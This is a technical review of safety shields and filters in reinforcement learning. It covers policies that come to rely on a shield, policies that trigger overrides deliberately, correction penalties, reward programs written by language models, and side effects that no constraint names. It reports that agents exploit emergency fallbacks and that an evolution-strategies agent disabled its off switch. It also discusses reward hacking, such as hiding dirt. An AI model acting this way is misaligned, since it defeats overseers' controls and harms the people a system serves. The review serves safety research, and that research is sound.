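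The shield protects one snake from running into the other snake or itself. While that snake travels along a corridor, the shield computes the risk of each exit at the next crossing, using a model of how the other snake chooses its turns. It blocks exits whose risk is above a threshold, but always leaves the safest one open.

In a first experiment, a simple learning agent trained and tested with the shield won 96 of 100 games, while one trained without it won 54. The researchers then trained four neural networks for 270,000 steps each. One had no shield, and another had a shield with a risk threshold of 0.01. The other two had "informed" shields, with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.5, which also gave the agent a penalty of 100 for every blocked action, even if it had not tried to take that action. The agent therefore received information about exits it could never explore.

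They repeated this with two hand-written rewards. The conservative one gave 30 points per apple, 100 for winning by eating apples and −100 for a loss or a tie, with no bonus for cutting off the opponent. Agents trained on it kept away from the other snake. The reckless reward gave only 10 points per apple but 100 for any kind of win, along with −100 for a loss and −50 for a tie.

During training, the shielded agents earned more than the unshielded ones under both rewards. Every 10,000 steps, the researchers paused training and ran each policy for 1,000 games without a shield. In these tests the order reversed, and under the conservative reward the policies trained without a shield earned clearly more and crashed less. Penalizing blocked actions reduced crashes considerably with the strict threshold but made little difference with the permissive one.

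The gap was larger under the reckless reward. At the end of training, Könighofer and colleagues ran each of these policies for 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with the strict shield:

| Training | Wins, shield off | Wins, shield on | Average reward, shield off |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 | 78.1 |
| Shield | 698 | 906 | 39.1 |
| Shield with penalties, threshold 0.01 | 776 | 919 | 60.3 |
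| Shield with penalties, threshold 0.5 | 741 | 925 | 45.1 |

With the shield on, the four policies performed almost identically, and the differences are small enough to be chance. None lost a game to a collision, so they lost only when the opponent ate its apples first. With the shield off, the policy trained with it won 172 fewer games than the one trained without it. The penalties recovered 78 of those wins at the strict threshold and 43 at the permissive one.

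Könighofer and colleagues suggest a reason why the penalties helped only partly. A shielded agent receives a penalty for a turn that might lead to a crash several moves later, while an unshielded agent receives one right after the move that causes the crash. The shielded agent may find the connection between the turn and the later crash harder to learn.

The measured benefit of a shield also depends on the comparison. In these results, the shield-trained policy won 208 fewer games per 1,000 with its shield switched off, but a policy trained and run without a shield won only 36 fewer than the shield-trained policy did with its shield on. Most of the apparent benefit therefore came from protecting the policy against a weakness that it would not have had, or not as badly, if it had trained without the shield. Wins are only a rough measure of safety, but the same distinction would apply to collisions.

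### What the reckless reward changed

Under the reckless reward, all three policies trained with a shield concentrated on cutting off the opponent instead of eating apples away from it. Cutting off a snake means getting close to it, which is dangerous without a shield. The shield removed most of that danger during training, so the riskier strategy earned more reward. The policies ended up both prone to entering tight spaces and poor at recognizing fatal turns.

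Reliance on the shield appeared under both the conservative and the reckless reward. The reckless reward probably made it worse, but the researchers used a different map for each reward, which may explain part of the difference.

The code for the two rewards would look almost the same. They differ in the points for an apple and a tie, and in whether the bonus of 100 covers every win. A language model writing a reward for Snake could plausibly produce either, and tests with the shield on would not show how much the choice mattered.

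The experiments don't show whether stronger optimization makes policies rely more on the shield, because the researchers did not vary optimization strength. All the networks had the same design and trained for the same number of steps. The researchers tested the policies every 10,000 steps during training, but they used these tests to compare training methods and did not report whether reliance grew over time. People wrote both rewards. Each row of results appears to come from one trained policy, so another training run might give somewhat different numbers.

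The comparison also favours training without a shield, because both rewards subtracted 100 points for losing, so an unshielded agent could learn from its crashes. When GPT-4 was given no safety instructions, the reward it wrote for a running robot had no term for collisions. With a reward like that, crashing freely during training won't make a policy more careful.

Even when the reward penalizes danger, unshielded training can fail. In one task of Pranger and Könighofer, an agent without a shield earned a reasonable reward but slipped into lava throughout training. In another, the unshielded agent never learned to avoid an opponent, and its reward stayed low. Their results cover only training, not how the shielded policies behave once the shield is removed, so they can't show whether those policies had learned to be safe.

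### Reliance in other tasks

A much larger study suggests that the Snake result extends beyond one game. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 agents with and without run-time assurance, the aerospace term for this kind of safety filter. They used four kinds of filter, several ways of connecting it to training, two learning algorithms and ten runs of each combination. They evaluated each finished policy 100 times, both with and without the filter. They concluded that training with a filter "always runs the risk of forming dependence". They also considered a well-defined reward essential for success, which is a concern when nobody has examined the reward.

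Removing the safety filter can ruin a policy's performance as well as its safety. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained a simulated drone to follow a figure of eight, with a perfect score of 250. The permitted space was 5 per cent smaller than the figure, so the reward for following the path encouraged the drone to leave that space.

One policy trained with the filter and a light penalty on the size of each correction scored 214 with the filter on and 31 with it off. The policies trained without the filter scored higher with it off. One of them scored 200 with the filter on and 222 with it off, because without the filter it could follow the path out of bounds.

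With a penalty ten times as heavy, the filter-trained policy averaged 210.7 both with and without the filter, but its results varied more than three times as much without it. Every policy, including this one, broke the constraints once the filter was off. Heavier penalties reduced the number of violations but did not eliminate them, so a policy that scores well without its filter is not necessarily safe without it.

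### Gradual removal

Other researchers have trained policies that stay much safer without a shield. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, used six grid tasks in which the agent sees only part of the situation, such as escaping from a faster robot with a limited field of view. The shield was active for the first 1,000 of 5,000 training episodes. The researchers then either switched it off at once or applied it with a probability that fell gradually from 1 to 0. The average numbers of violations were:

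| Training | Violations during training | Violations afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

The policies in the last two rows no longer had a shield in the later tests, so these results measure safety without it. The second row doesn't measure reliance on the shield, because the shield stayed on.

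In the grid tasks, even sudden removal of the shield left fewer violations than training with no shield at all. This seems to contradict the Snake result, but the grid agents kept learning for 4,000 episodes after they lost the shield, while the Snake policies were tested without that preparation. The grid tasks also gave little reward along the way, so an agent without a shield often failed to find the goal. An agent that had already found a safe route behind the shield could keep using it.

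Gradual removal seems to teach caution, though the strength of this evidence depends on how quickly the probability of applying the shield fell. A shield that still applied half the time would itself have prevented many violations during training. Carr and colleagues recommend removal mainly when the shield is too conservative and a violation would be unfortunate but not critical. At the hospital, even 27 collisions would be acceptable only in simulation.

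Guerrier and colleagues tried another way to remove the filter gradually. At each step near the obstacle, their robot executed a weighted average of its own action and the filter's action, and the filter's weight shrank to zero over training. The robot first learned to reach the goal and later learned to avoid the obstacle. Tested without the filter, it kept its high reward and could recover from a collision and reach the goal. In a repeat of the test on a real four-wheeled robot, the paths closely matched the simulated ones. An agent trained with no filter learned neither to reach the goal nor to avoid the obstacle reliably.

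Gradual removal works by letting the policy experience what the shield used to prevent. It can only teach the policy to avoid collisions if they lower its total reward, as they did in these experiments through a penalty or a lost chance at the goal. If a reward written by a language model doesn't penalize collisions and a collision doesn't slow the robot down, gradual removal could instead teach the policy that driving into people is acceptable.

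### Training with control barrier functions

Another approach keeps the filter on throughout training and adds a separate charge for needing it. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, used a control barrier function, which is a function $h$ that is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary. For a robot in a room with obstacles, $h$ can be the distance to the nearest one. If the robot moves with velocity $v$, the filter requires

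$$\nabla h \cdot v \ge -\alpha h$$

In words, the closer the robot gets to an obstacle, the more slowly it may approach it. If $\alpha = 1$, it may approach at 2 metres per second from 2 metres away, but only at 0.5 from half a metre away. When a proposal $v_{\text{policy}}$ breaks this rule, the filter executes the nearest permitted velocity $v_{\text{safe}}$. The reward also gets an extra term,

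$$r_{\text{cbf}} = \min\big(\nabla h \cdot v_{\text{policy}} + \alpha h,\; 0\big) + e^{-\lVert v_{\text{policy}} - v_{\text{safe}} \rVert^2/\sigma^2} - 1$$

which is zero for safe proposals and negative for unsafe ones. It depends on the proposal and not only on what the robot did, so "faster" and "brake" no longer have the same value.

The researchers trained four versions of a simple navigation policy and tested them in 1,000 random environments. The figures are success rates in per cent:

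| Training | Filter on | Filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0 | 92.7 |
| Filter only | 98.8 | 38.7 |
| Penalty only | Not tested | 91.9 |
| Neither | Not tested | 51.4 |

As in Snake, the policy trained with only the filter did worse when the filter was off than the policy trained without one. With the filter on, it succeeded about as often as the policy trained with the penalty.

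Most of the retained safety came from the penalty, since the policy trained with the penalty alone did almost as well as the one trained with both the penalty and the filter. The filter's clearest benefit was faster and safer training, but it may also have made the policy more robust. When the researchers added random disturbances to the robot's movement, the policy trained with both succeeded 91.7 per cent of the time without the filter, compared with 87.6 per cent for the policy trained with the penalty alone.

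The size of the penalty probably mattered a lot. In the navigation task, the researchers multiplied the penalty by 100 and set $\sigma$ to 0.5. A robot that proposes 0.8 metres per second where the limit is 0.5 then loses about 60 points in that step. Moving towards the goal at full speed earns 20, and reaching the goal earns 1. If a language model rewrote the task reward to give a thousand points for progress, the same penalty might no longer be enough. How much safety the policy retains then depends on the scale of the reward program, even though the safety rules were kept outside that program to avoid such a dependence.

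Yang and colleagues also trained a humanoid robot this way and ran it without a filter. It walked around obstacles even when following its commands would have made it hit them, and it climbed 30-centimetre stairs where a robot without this training stumbled. These demonstrations show that a policy can retain some safe behaviour on real hardware, but they don't measure how often it would fail. Even in the simpler simulated task, removing the filter raised the failure rate from 1.0 to 7.3 per cent.

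### An override that ends the episode

In *CBF-RL*, the robot keeps earning task reward after an override, so that reward can outweigh the penalty. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) removes this possibility. When the system overrides an action, a backup policy takes the real robot to safety, but the learning algorithm receives a record in which the episode ended at that moment with a penalty of 1. The policy gets no reward for anything that happens later.

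They prove a guarantee for the final policy $\hat\pi$ after the intervention mechanism is gone. If $\bar V$ is the probability of failure, with later failures counting for less, then

$$\bar V^{\hat\pi} \le \bar V^{\mu} + \varepsilon$$

Here $\mu$ is the backup policy, and $\varepsilon$ is how far the trained policy's return falls short of the best possible return in the modified task. If the backup policy has a 1 per cent chance of failing and $\varepsilon$ is 0.02, the final policy has at most a 3 per cent chance of failing. Stronger optimization reduces $\varepsilon$ and so tightens the guarantee, so in this case better training should make a policy less reliant on its shield.

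The guarantee assumes that the reward in each step lies between 0 and 1, so continuing is never worse than stopping. Many reward programs break that assumption, including the one for the hospital robot, which subtracts a little for every second. If the robot would lose 5 points for waiting time on a difficult delivery, it could do better by triggering an override and losing only 1. An engineer can avoid this by rescaling the reward, but has to do it for every new program. With this method, the policy may also never discover a good strategy that passes through states where the shield intervenes.

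Wagener and colleagues report that policies trained this way on simulated robots could run safely without intervention. As in the other studies of retained safety, people designed the rewards, and the researchers did not set out to compare weak optimizers with strong ones.

### When reliance does harm

Some researchers see no reason to avoid reliance on the shield. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues write that it is not a problem if the filter stays on after training, as they assume it does. Oh and colleagues also use one filter both to train and to run the policy, and they prove that in this setting an idealized filter does not reduce long-run reward. *Learning When to Act* (2026) treats the shield as a safety floor that the policy can use. On this view, the shield is part of the system, as brakes are part of a car, and the policy need not be safe without it. The Snake results also support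 this view, since all four policies did equally well with the shield on.

But the shield may not always be on when the policy needs it. Some shields need more computing power than a robot carries, which is one reason Yang and colleagues wanted a humanoid that could walk without one. The Snake shield computes risks during the game, and its designers can't guarantee that it will finish before the next crossing, so they recommend it only where the agent can wait. If the hospital robot is already moving towards a patient, a shield that finishes too late won't protect the patient.

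A running shield can also miss a danger because its model is wrong. Carr and colleagues prove that their shield doesn't need the probability of each event, but its model must include every event that can happen. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns the model from data instead, and guarantees safety with high confidence but not certainty.

Suppose the hospital's shield misses one dangerous situation in 100, independently of the policy's own errors. In 10,000 dangerous situations, a careful policy that would itself act unsafely in 5 per cent of them then causes 5 collisions, while a reliant policy that would act unsafely in 80 per cent causes 80. The difference would be smaller if the shield and the policy used the same faulty sensor, since even a careful policy can't avoid a glass door that it doesn't detect.

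A policy that relies on its shield can also get into dangerous situations more often, as the shielded snakes did when they started to cut off their opponent. This matters most for shields that accept a small risk at each step, because the policy then takes that risk more often. The strict Snake shield prevented every collision in the final tests, but a more permissive shield, or one with a less accurate model of the opponent, might not.

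A measurement of how much a policy relies on the shield applies only to that policy. If a language model writes a new reward program and the engineer retrains the robot, the engineer needs to repeat the test even though the shield is the same. The new policy could rely on the shield much more while its collision rate with the shield on stays at zero.

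## How policies make use of overrides and fallback actions

Besides relying on its shield, a policy can learn to trigger overrides on purpose if the fallback action leads to more reward than anything it could do itself. Whether it does depends on what the fallback action is and what the reward program rewards.

### The fallback as an extra action

Behind a shield $\phi$, the actions that a policy can bring about in state $s$ are

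$$A_\phi(s) = \{\phi(s,a) : a \in A\}$$

The policy can take any action that the shield doesn't override. It can also get the fallback action by proposing something unsafe. If the fallback is ordinary braking, this adds no new option, because the policy could have braked anyway. But if the fallback is an emergency brake that the policy doesn't control, the policy has one more action than its designers gave it. The emergency brake's very short stopping distance is useful if the reward program penalizes time, but the same stop lowers the reward if the program rewards smooth driving.

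There is some evidence that policies can use a shield's protection to earn more reward. In *Learning When to Act*, policies balanced simulated systems such as a pendulum and chose how long to wait between control updates, since longer waits save communication. On the pendulum, the average wait was 0.385 seconds with a shield and a penalty for triggering it, and 0.266 seconds without either. The comparison removed the shield and the penalty together, so it can't separate their effects.

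Some learning algorithms ignore overrides. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, analysed what happens when the executed action differs from the chosen one. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action, ignores overrides if it records the action that the robot executed. It then learns the best policy for a world without a shield. Evolution strategies, which try out whole policies and keep those with the highest total reward, adapt to overrides.

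In one test, a supervisor could stop an agent crossing a grid unless the agent first pressed a button that disabled its off switch. The agent trained with evolution strategies pressed the button, and the Q-learning agent did not. In another test, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, but drinking made many of its later moves random. This time the Q-learning agent made the worse choice and drank, because it ignored the effect on its later actions.

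Q-learning is therefore not a complete solution. The proof also requires the agent to execute every action in every state again and again, and a shield that always blocks the same action prevents this. PPO, which many of the robot experiments use, has to record the proposed action, so the results of overrides influence what it learns.

### Four kinds of fallback

When a shield rejects an action, several safe replacements may be available. In the earlier example, where the robot travels at speed 2 with four free cells in front of an obstacle, the shield blocks "faster" but allows "keep speed" and "brake".

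A random fallback picks a safe action at random. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2022) uses a version that sets the probability of blocked actions to zero and scales up the rest, so the safe actions keep their relative probabilities. If the policy chooses "faster" 70 per cent of the time, "keep speed" 20 per cent and "brake" 10 per cent, and the shield blocks "faster", the robot keeps its speed two thirds of the time and brakes one third.

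A fixed controller always responds the same way, for instance by braking. Engineers like this option because they only need to verify one simple controller. A third kind of fallback takes the safe action nearest to the proposed one, which here is "keep speed". The fourth predicts the reward that would follow each safe action and takes the action with the highest predicted reward.

The choice affects more than the next step. Suppose the policy proposes "faster" every time until the robot stops:

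| Fallback | Speed after each step | Cells covered | Overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always brake | 1, 2, 1, 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Nearest safe action | 2, 1, 1, 0 | 4 | 4 |

Both robots stop just short of the obstacle after four steps. The first slows down, speeds up and slows down again, while the second never speeds up. A reward program that counts only progress and time gives them the same score.

Hamilton and colleagues compared fixed controllers with nearest-action filters during training, in a task where one spacecraft had to dock with another. Agents trained with a nearest-action filter succeeded earlier, but those with a fixed controller needed less data to reach a high return. The researchers attribute this to the fixed controller taking over only at the last moment, which let the agents explore more before then.

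### Fallbacks chosen by predicted reward

A fixed fallback can keep a robot safe and still prevent it from ever finishing its task. In *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) trained an agent to cross a small grid, with 50 points for reaching the goal, −50 for a collision and −1 for each step. After training, they put new obstacles across its route. A shield that replaced every unsafe move with "stop" left the agent in front of an obstacle forever, because the trained policy kept proposing the same unsafe move.

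Their predictive shield simulates the next few steps, including its own corrections, and updates the agent's estimates of future reward before choosing a safe action. The agent went round in a loop when the shield looked no further than the current step. With one step of lookahead, it found a way around, and its routes averaged about 6 per cent longer than the shortest safe ones.

In a second grid, the obstacle was a gate that opened at the third time step. Stopping was the best response, and the simple shield beat the predictive one by about 6 per cent. Jin and colleagues point out that the detour would have been better if the gate had stayed shut until the seventh step or later. So no fixed fallback is best in every case, even in a small grid with a simple reward.

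A drawback of a predictive fallback is that the language model's reward program influences which safe action the shield takes, although the list of safe actions stays the same. With a program like Haiku's for DoorKey, which rewarded every step forward, the shield, too, could send the agent in safe circles. A new reward program would also change $\phi$, so the shield would no longer be fixed in the sense used so far. This follows from how the method works, but Jin and colleagues did not test it. They wrote a simple reward by hand and added the shield after training, so the policy could not adapt to it.

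### A backup controller that takes over

Recovery-based shields keep the fixed backup controller but check in advance whether it can still bring the system to safety. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) developed one for systems whose dynamics are initially unknown. The shield learns a model of the dynamics that also estimates its own uncertainty. Before each step, it predicts what would happen if the policy acted once and the backup controller then took over. It allows the action only if the system would very probably stay safe and reach a region where the backup can keep it safe indefinitely. Otherwise the backup acts immediately.

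Two of their results show how much a fallback's value depends on the reward. In both tasks, a cart had to keep a pole from falling. When the shielded agent was rewarded for keeping the pole upright, it averaged 200 points, as high as any method tested. When it was rewarded for moving at a target speed, it averaged only 31. CPO, which limits expected cost and has no shield, averaged 152 on that second task but was safe only 98 per cent of the time. The backup controller steers the system towards a resting point, which suits the first reward but conflicts with the second.

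The researchers also compared two older shields, MPS and Dynamic MPS. MPS uses a fixed recovery controller, while Dynamic MPS searches for a recovery plan that is both safe and good for the task. Both were perfectly safe on all ten tasks. Dynamic MPS earned more reward on six, the same on three and less on one. Several of these differences are small compared with the variation between the five training runs, but overall the results favour choosing the fallback with the task in mind.

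On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the new shield intervened at every step, so the trained policy had no influence on the robot's behaviour. The backup controller still collected the full survival bonus of 1,000 points, slightly less than CPO's 1,005. Readers could not tell from the score alone that the policy was never used, so it is worth reporting how often a shield intervenes.

Goodall and Belardinelli's training method gives the policy little incentive to seek overrides. The policy trains inside the learned model without the shield, and the reward drops to zero from the first unsafe step onwards, so the policy never gets any reward from being overridden. It was still unsafe without the shield at the end of training.

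### Oscillation at the boundary

The braking robot in the table above speeds up again as soon as the shield allows it. Control engineers call this chattering, where the policy repeatedly moves towards a boundary and the filter pushes it back. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2023), in *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters*, warn that chattering can also undermine safety, because the filter's model may be inaccurate for such rapid changes.

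An ordinary predictive filter makes the smallest correction that keeps the system safe, but it measures only the correction at the current step. It can therefore let a drone fly right up to the boundary and then correct it sharply. The researchers' filter simulates what the controller would propose over the next $M$ steps and minimizes the corrections over the whole period:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{M-1} 0.85^j \,\lVert \pi(x_j) - u_j \rVert^2$$

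Here $x_j$ is the predicted state after $j$ steps, $\pi(x_j)$ is the action the controller proposes there, and $u_j$ is the filter's planned action. Corrections further in the future get less weight.

They tested it on a small real drone that tried to fly 1.5 metres to either side of its starting point, although the filter allowed only 0.75. The averages over five flights with each filter were:

| | One step ahead | Ten steps ahead |
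|---|---|---|
| Oscillation near the boundary, peak to peak | 16.3 cm | 3.6 cm |
| Largest correction | 0.46 m | 0.30 m |
| Total size of corrections | 2.96 m | 2.03 m |
| Steps with a correction, out of 497 | 76 | 194 |

The better filter intervened more than twice as often, but more gently. Ranking the two filters by their number of overrides would have put them in the wrong order, and a fixed penalty per override would have penalized the smoother flight more. The better filter also needs more computation, about 60 per cent more in simulation.

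The drone's controller followed a fixed formula and had not been trained on a reward, so its oscillation came from its interaction with the filter. In simulations that included trained policies, the new filter also reduced abrupt changes in the controls. Whether a trained policy would learn to avoid chattering on its own depends on its reward. Training won't discourage chattering if the reward program has no term for smooth motion and chattering doesn't slow the robot down.

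### The price of an override

Now suppose the hospital robot can trigger the emergency brake on its way to a lift. If it leaves the braking to the filter, it drives at full speed until the last moment and arrives in 6 seconds. If it brakes itself, it has to use its own weaker brake earlier and takes 8. The reward program subtracts $w$ points per second, and the engineer subtracts a further $p$ points for the override. The two returns are

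$$-6w - p \quad \text{and} \quad -8w$$

so the robot does better by braking itself only if $p > 2w$. At one point per second, the penalty has to be above 2.

The engineer might choose a penalty of 5 to be safe. Relying on the filter then scores −11 and self-braking scores −8, so a well-trained robot brakes itself. If a language model later rewrites the reward program and makes time ten times as important, relying on the filter scores −65 and self-braking scores −80, so the same training now favours the emergency brake. The penalty would have to exceed 20 to reverse this, but it is still 5, and the filter is also unchanged. Such a rewrite is plausible, since GPT-4 raised one weight fivefold in a single revision of the reward for balancing on a yoga ball.

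If the penalty applies at every control step, the threshold also depends on the control frequency. When the filter brakes for 10 steps, the original threshold of 2 points becomes 0.2 per step. If the engineer halves the control frequency, the same stop lasts 5 steps and the threshold rises to 0.4. A limit on the expected number of overrides would avoid the scaling problem, because its multiplier adjusts to the reward, but the robot could then trigger overrides up to that limit.

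A weakly trained robot might never discover the emergency brake, so it would look well behaved even if the reward had no penalty for using it. This example is hypothetical, and no experiment has tested it with a reward written by a language model and optimizers of different strengths.

The closest experiment is the spacecraft docking task. The filter enforced a speed limit that fell as the spacecraft approached its target, from about 0.5 metres per second at 150 metres to 0.24 at 20 metres. Agents received 0.0125 points for every metre of progress and 1 point for docking. Some also lost 0.001 points for every step in which the filter intervened, so intervention at every step of a 1,000-step episode would subtract only 1 point, the same amount they received for docking.

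With one of the fixed-controller filters, this penalty had opposite effects in two versions of the task. It lowered the success rate with the filter on from 92 to 73 per cent in the two-dimensional version, but raised it from 50 to 89 per cent in the three-dimensional version. Chance may explain part of this difference, because each figure covers ten training runs and Hamilton and colleagues found that the random starting point of training had a large influence. They left the effect of the penalty's size to future work. People set the reward values, rather than a language model. The results also don't show that agents exploited the overrides, because they measure success and not the time saved by leaving braking to the filter.

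### What a correction penalty does to the objective

A year after their work on chattering, the same researchers did vary the size of the penalty. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues made three changes to ordinary training. The filter corrected the drone's actions during training, the reward included a penalty for the squared size of each correction, and every episode began in a state from which the filter could guarantee safety. With penalty weight $\alpha$, training maximizes

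$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \Big( r_t - \alpha\,\lVert a_t - \phi(s_t,a_t) \rVert^2 \Big)\Big]$$

The task was the simulated figure of eight described earlier, where a perfect score is 250. The table gives the task reward, excluding penalties, measured with the filter on. The last column measures how abruptly the controls changed.

| Training | Task reward | Change in controls |
|---|---|---|
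| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 16.4 |
| No filter, 0.1 points lost per violation | 210.3 | 4.7 |
| All three changes, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 212.6 | 9.4 |
| All three changes, $\alpha = 1$ | 214.1 | 7.5 |
| All three changes, $\alpha = 10$ | 210.7 | 3.8 |
| All three changes, $\alpha = 100$ | 202.4 | 3.0 |

A moderate penalty gave the highest reward, while a heavy one gave the smoothest flight but lost most of the gain in reward. The standard deviations are about 14 points, so the exact penalty that maximizes reward is uncertain. The advantage over the best policy trained without a filter was only 2 per cent. The clearer benefit came during training, where violations fell from 83 per cent of steps to 0.2 per cent. In a test on a real drone, the reward rose from 264 with none of the three changes to 316 with all three and $\alpha = 1$, out of a maximum of 375. Training with a plain penalty for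 violations and no filter reached 312.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues acknowledge that penalizing corrections does not maximize the true reward. In principle, though, the penalty need not cost anything. Take any policy $\pi$ and replace it with one that directly proposes whatever the filter would have executed:

$$\pi'(s) = \phi(s, \pi(s))$$

If the filter doesn't change safe actions, $\pi'$ moves the drone in the same way, earns the same task reward and incurs no penalty. So the penalty doesn't affect the best achievable behaviour and only breaks ties between safe and unsafe proposals in favour of the safe ones.

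The fall at $\alpha = 100$ probably comes from imperfect training. PPO adds random variation to a policy's actions, so a drone that aims exactly for the boundary of the permitted space will often overshoot and incur the penalty. When the penalty is heavy, the drone learns to stay further inside, which takes it away from a path that runs partly outside.

The argument also fails for the hospital robot's emergency brake, because the robot cannot propose that action directly. In this case the penalty changes which behaviour is best, and the robot gives up the two seconds that the emergency brake would have saved.

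Like the override penalty, $\alpha$ has to match the scale of the reward. If a language model multiplied the drone's reward by 100, an $\alpha$ of 1 would act like 0.01, a tenth of the smallest weight the researchers tested.

### When a safe fallback is costly

Ideally, the penalty for an override would match the harm the override does, which may include delay, wear or inconvenience to other people. A penalty high enough to stop the robot from using the emergency brake may be too high. If an emergency stop does no harm, making the robot brake on its own wastes two seconds on every trip.

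Delay is the best supported of these drawbacks. The agent that Jin and colleagues left in front of an obstacle never reached its destination, although every stop was safe. It lost a point for each step it waited, so its reward at least reflected the delay. If a generated reward program includes neither a time penalty nor a reward for finishing, the policy loses no reward by waiting behind the shield forever.

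Wear is plausible but less well supported. The drone experiments measured oscillation and abrupt control changes, which could strain motors and brakes, but they did not measure damage. An engineer would have to find out separately how many hard stops a brake can take. If brake replacement is equivalent to losing half a second per emergency stop, a stop that saves the robot two seconds is still worthwhile.

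Effects on other people are easier to overlook because the robot's own reward may not include them. None of these experiments measured them. Suppose the emergency stop saves the robot 2 seconds but leaves it blocking a doorway, so that three people wait four seconds each, or 12 seconds in total. If the hospital values everyone's time equally, at one point per second, the penalty for an override should be 12 points, and the robot should brake itself. With a penalty of 1 point, a strongly optimized robot would block the doorway on every trip, and the shield would record a safe stop each time.

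## Harms that no constraint names

The robot that blocks a doorway during an emergency stop does a harm that the shield's specification doesn't mention. Policies can also cause such unnamed harms without any override, through actions that the shield has no reason to block. If the shield blocks one harmful behaviour, training may even lead the policy to another. The argument for expecting this goes as follows:

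1. The reward program gives some harmful behaviours more reward than the intended one.
2. The constraints rule out only some of these behaviours.
3. A stronger optimizer finds more of the ones that remain.
4. So as optimization gets stronger, harm can move from named forms to unnamed ones.

### Three ways past a crowd

Suppose the hospital robot comes to a crowded corridor. It can push through the crowd (A), cut through a fire door and leave it open (B), or wait for the corridor to clear (C). The shield's only rule forbids collisions with people.

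| Behaviour | Reward | True value | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: push through the crowd | 10 | −50 | Blocks it |
| B: leave a fire door open | 9 | −20 | Allows it |
| C: wait | 7 | 7 | Allows it |

An engineer trains one policy with the shield and another without it. If training is weak and finds only A and C, the unshielded policy picks A and the shielded one picks C, so the shield's benefit is 7 − (−50) = 57. More thorough training also finds B. The unshielded policy still picks A, but the shielded one now picks B, and the benefit falls to −20 − (−50) = 30. Neither shielded robot hits anyone, so both have a named-violation rate of zero.

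The shield still helps here, because leaving a fire door open is less bad than injuring people. But if the door protected the intensive care unit and B's true value were −80, the shield would make the outcome 30 units worse.

The shield can shift the policy from A to B only if B's reward is between 7 and 10. The policy would pick B even without the shield if the reward were above 10, and would wait if it were below 7. The argument therefore applies only when the shield permits a harmful substitute that earns a higher reward than the intended behaviour, and many tasks may not have one.

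### Flawed rewards that do no harm

As described earlier, rewards written by language models often leave out harms, but a flawed reward does not necessarily favour harmful behaviour. The DoorKey agent, for example, walked in circles but hurt nobody. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) note in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that most published examples of reward hacking are benign and that designers can typically fix them by changing the objective.

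Potential-based shaping would remove some of the risk, since it leaves the best policy unchanged. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) recommends it for rewards based on a language model's output, and notes that Eureka and a similar system, Text2Reward, use a more general form of reward, so a bad output can change which policy is best. But shaping only adds guidance to an existing score. If the hospital's own score counts only deliveries and time, B beats C before the language model adds anything.

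### Vases and fire doors

The claim that constraints cover only some harms goes back at least to Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They give the example of a robot moving a box across a room with a vase in its path. If only moving the box earns reward, the robot will probably knock over the vase. The designer can penalize that, but the robot could also short-circuit a socket or damage a wall, and it may not be feasible to list every such disruption. They call these harms negative side effects. Their warning that an agent may cause a major disruption for even a tiny advantage on its task applies to the corridor, where the advantage is two points.

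They also expect side effects to be bad on average, because the present state of the world partly reflects what people want. For example, a robot that opens a closed fire door undoes something a person did for a reason, even if nobody told the robot the reason.

In *Nearest unblocked strategy*, the AI alignment writer Eliezer Yudkowsky supposes that an AI's criterion favours a bad option $X$, and that its designers add a penalty $P$ meant to exclude everything like it. The next-best option may then be $X'$, the one most similar to $X$ that doesn't trigger $P$. For example, if an AI has the goal of making people happy and its designers forbid it to administer heroin, it is likely to find another chemical or trick with much the same effect.

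He also explains why a penalty can seem to work at first. The system settles on acceptable behaviour, and the problem returns only when a wider range of policies becomes available. In the corridor, the collision rule looks sufficient until training produces a policy involving the fire door.

Yudkowsky lists three preconditions: the system chooses options for their consequences or searches in some similar way, the domain is too rich for anyone to describe all the neighbours of $X$, and the system lacks a complete definition of what people value. Noughts and crosses fails the second condition. If a player may not use the centre square, one can check the other eight and confirm that none plays almost the same role. Chess fails the third, because a chess program has a complete definition of winning, so its designers don't need an endless series of patches.

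Some reinforcement learning tasks are also small enough to check for harms that the constraints omit. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) identifies two ways for a cleaning agent to look better than it is: hiding dirt, and picking it up without delivering it. The paper defines a cost of 1 for each step in which the agent covers dirt, plus 1 if the agent is still carrying dirt at the end. Any third trick would add nothing to this cost, but the gridworld may not allow one.

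A single rule can exclude many behaviours that its designers never imagined. A collision shield checks where an action leads, so it covers every way of driving into someone. A rule that fire doors must not stay open would be just as broad. Such rules still miss the kinds of harm that nobody thought to mention, and a hospital probably has more of those than a grid world.

### Objectives that omit features

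Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove that under certain conditions, leaving attributes that people value out of a robot's objective must eventually make people worse off. In their model, a state of the world $s$ consists of $L$ attributes, such as how fast parcels arrive and how intact they are. People's utility $U(s)$ increases with every attribute, but the robot maximizes a proxy that includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so only states with $C(s) \le 0$ are possible, where $C$ also increases with every attribute. Each attribute $i$ has a minimum value $b_i$.

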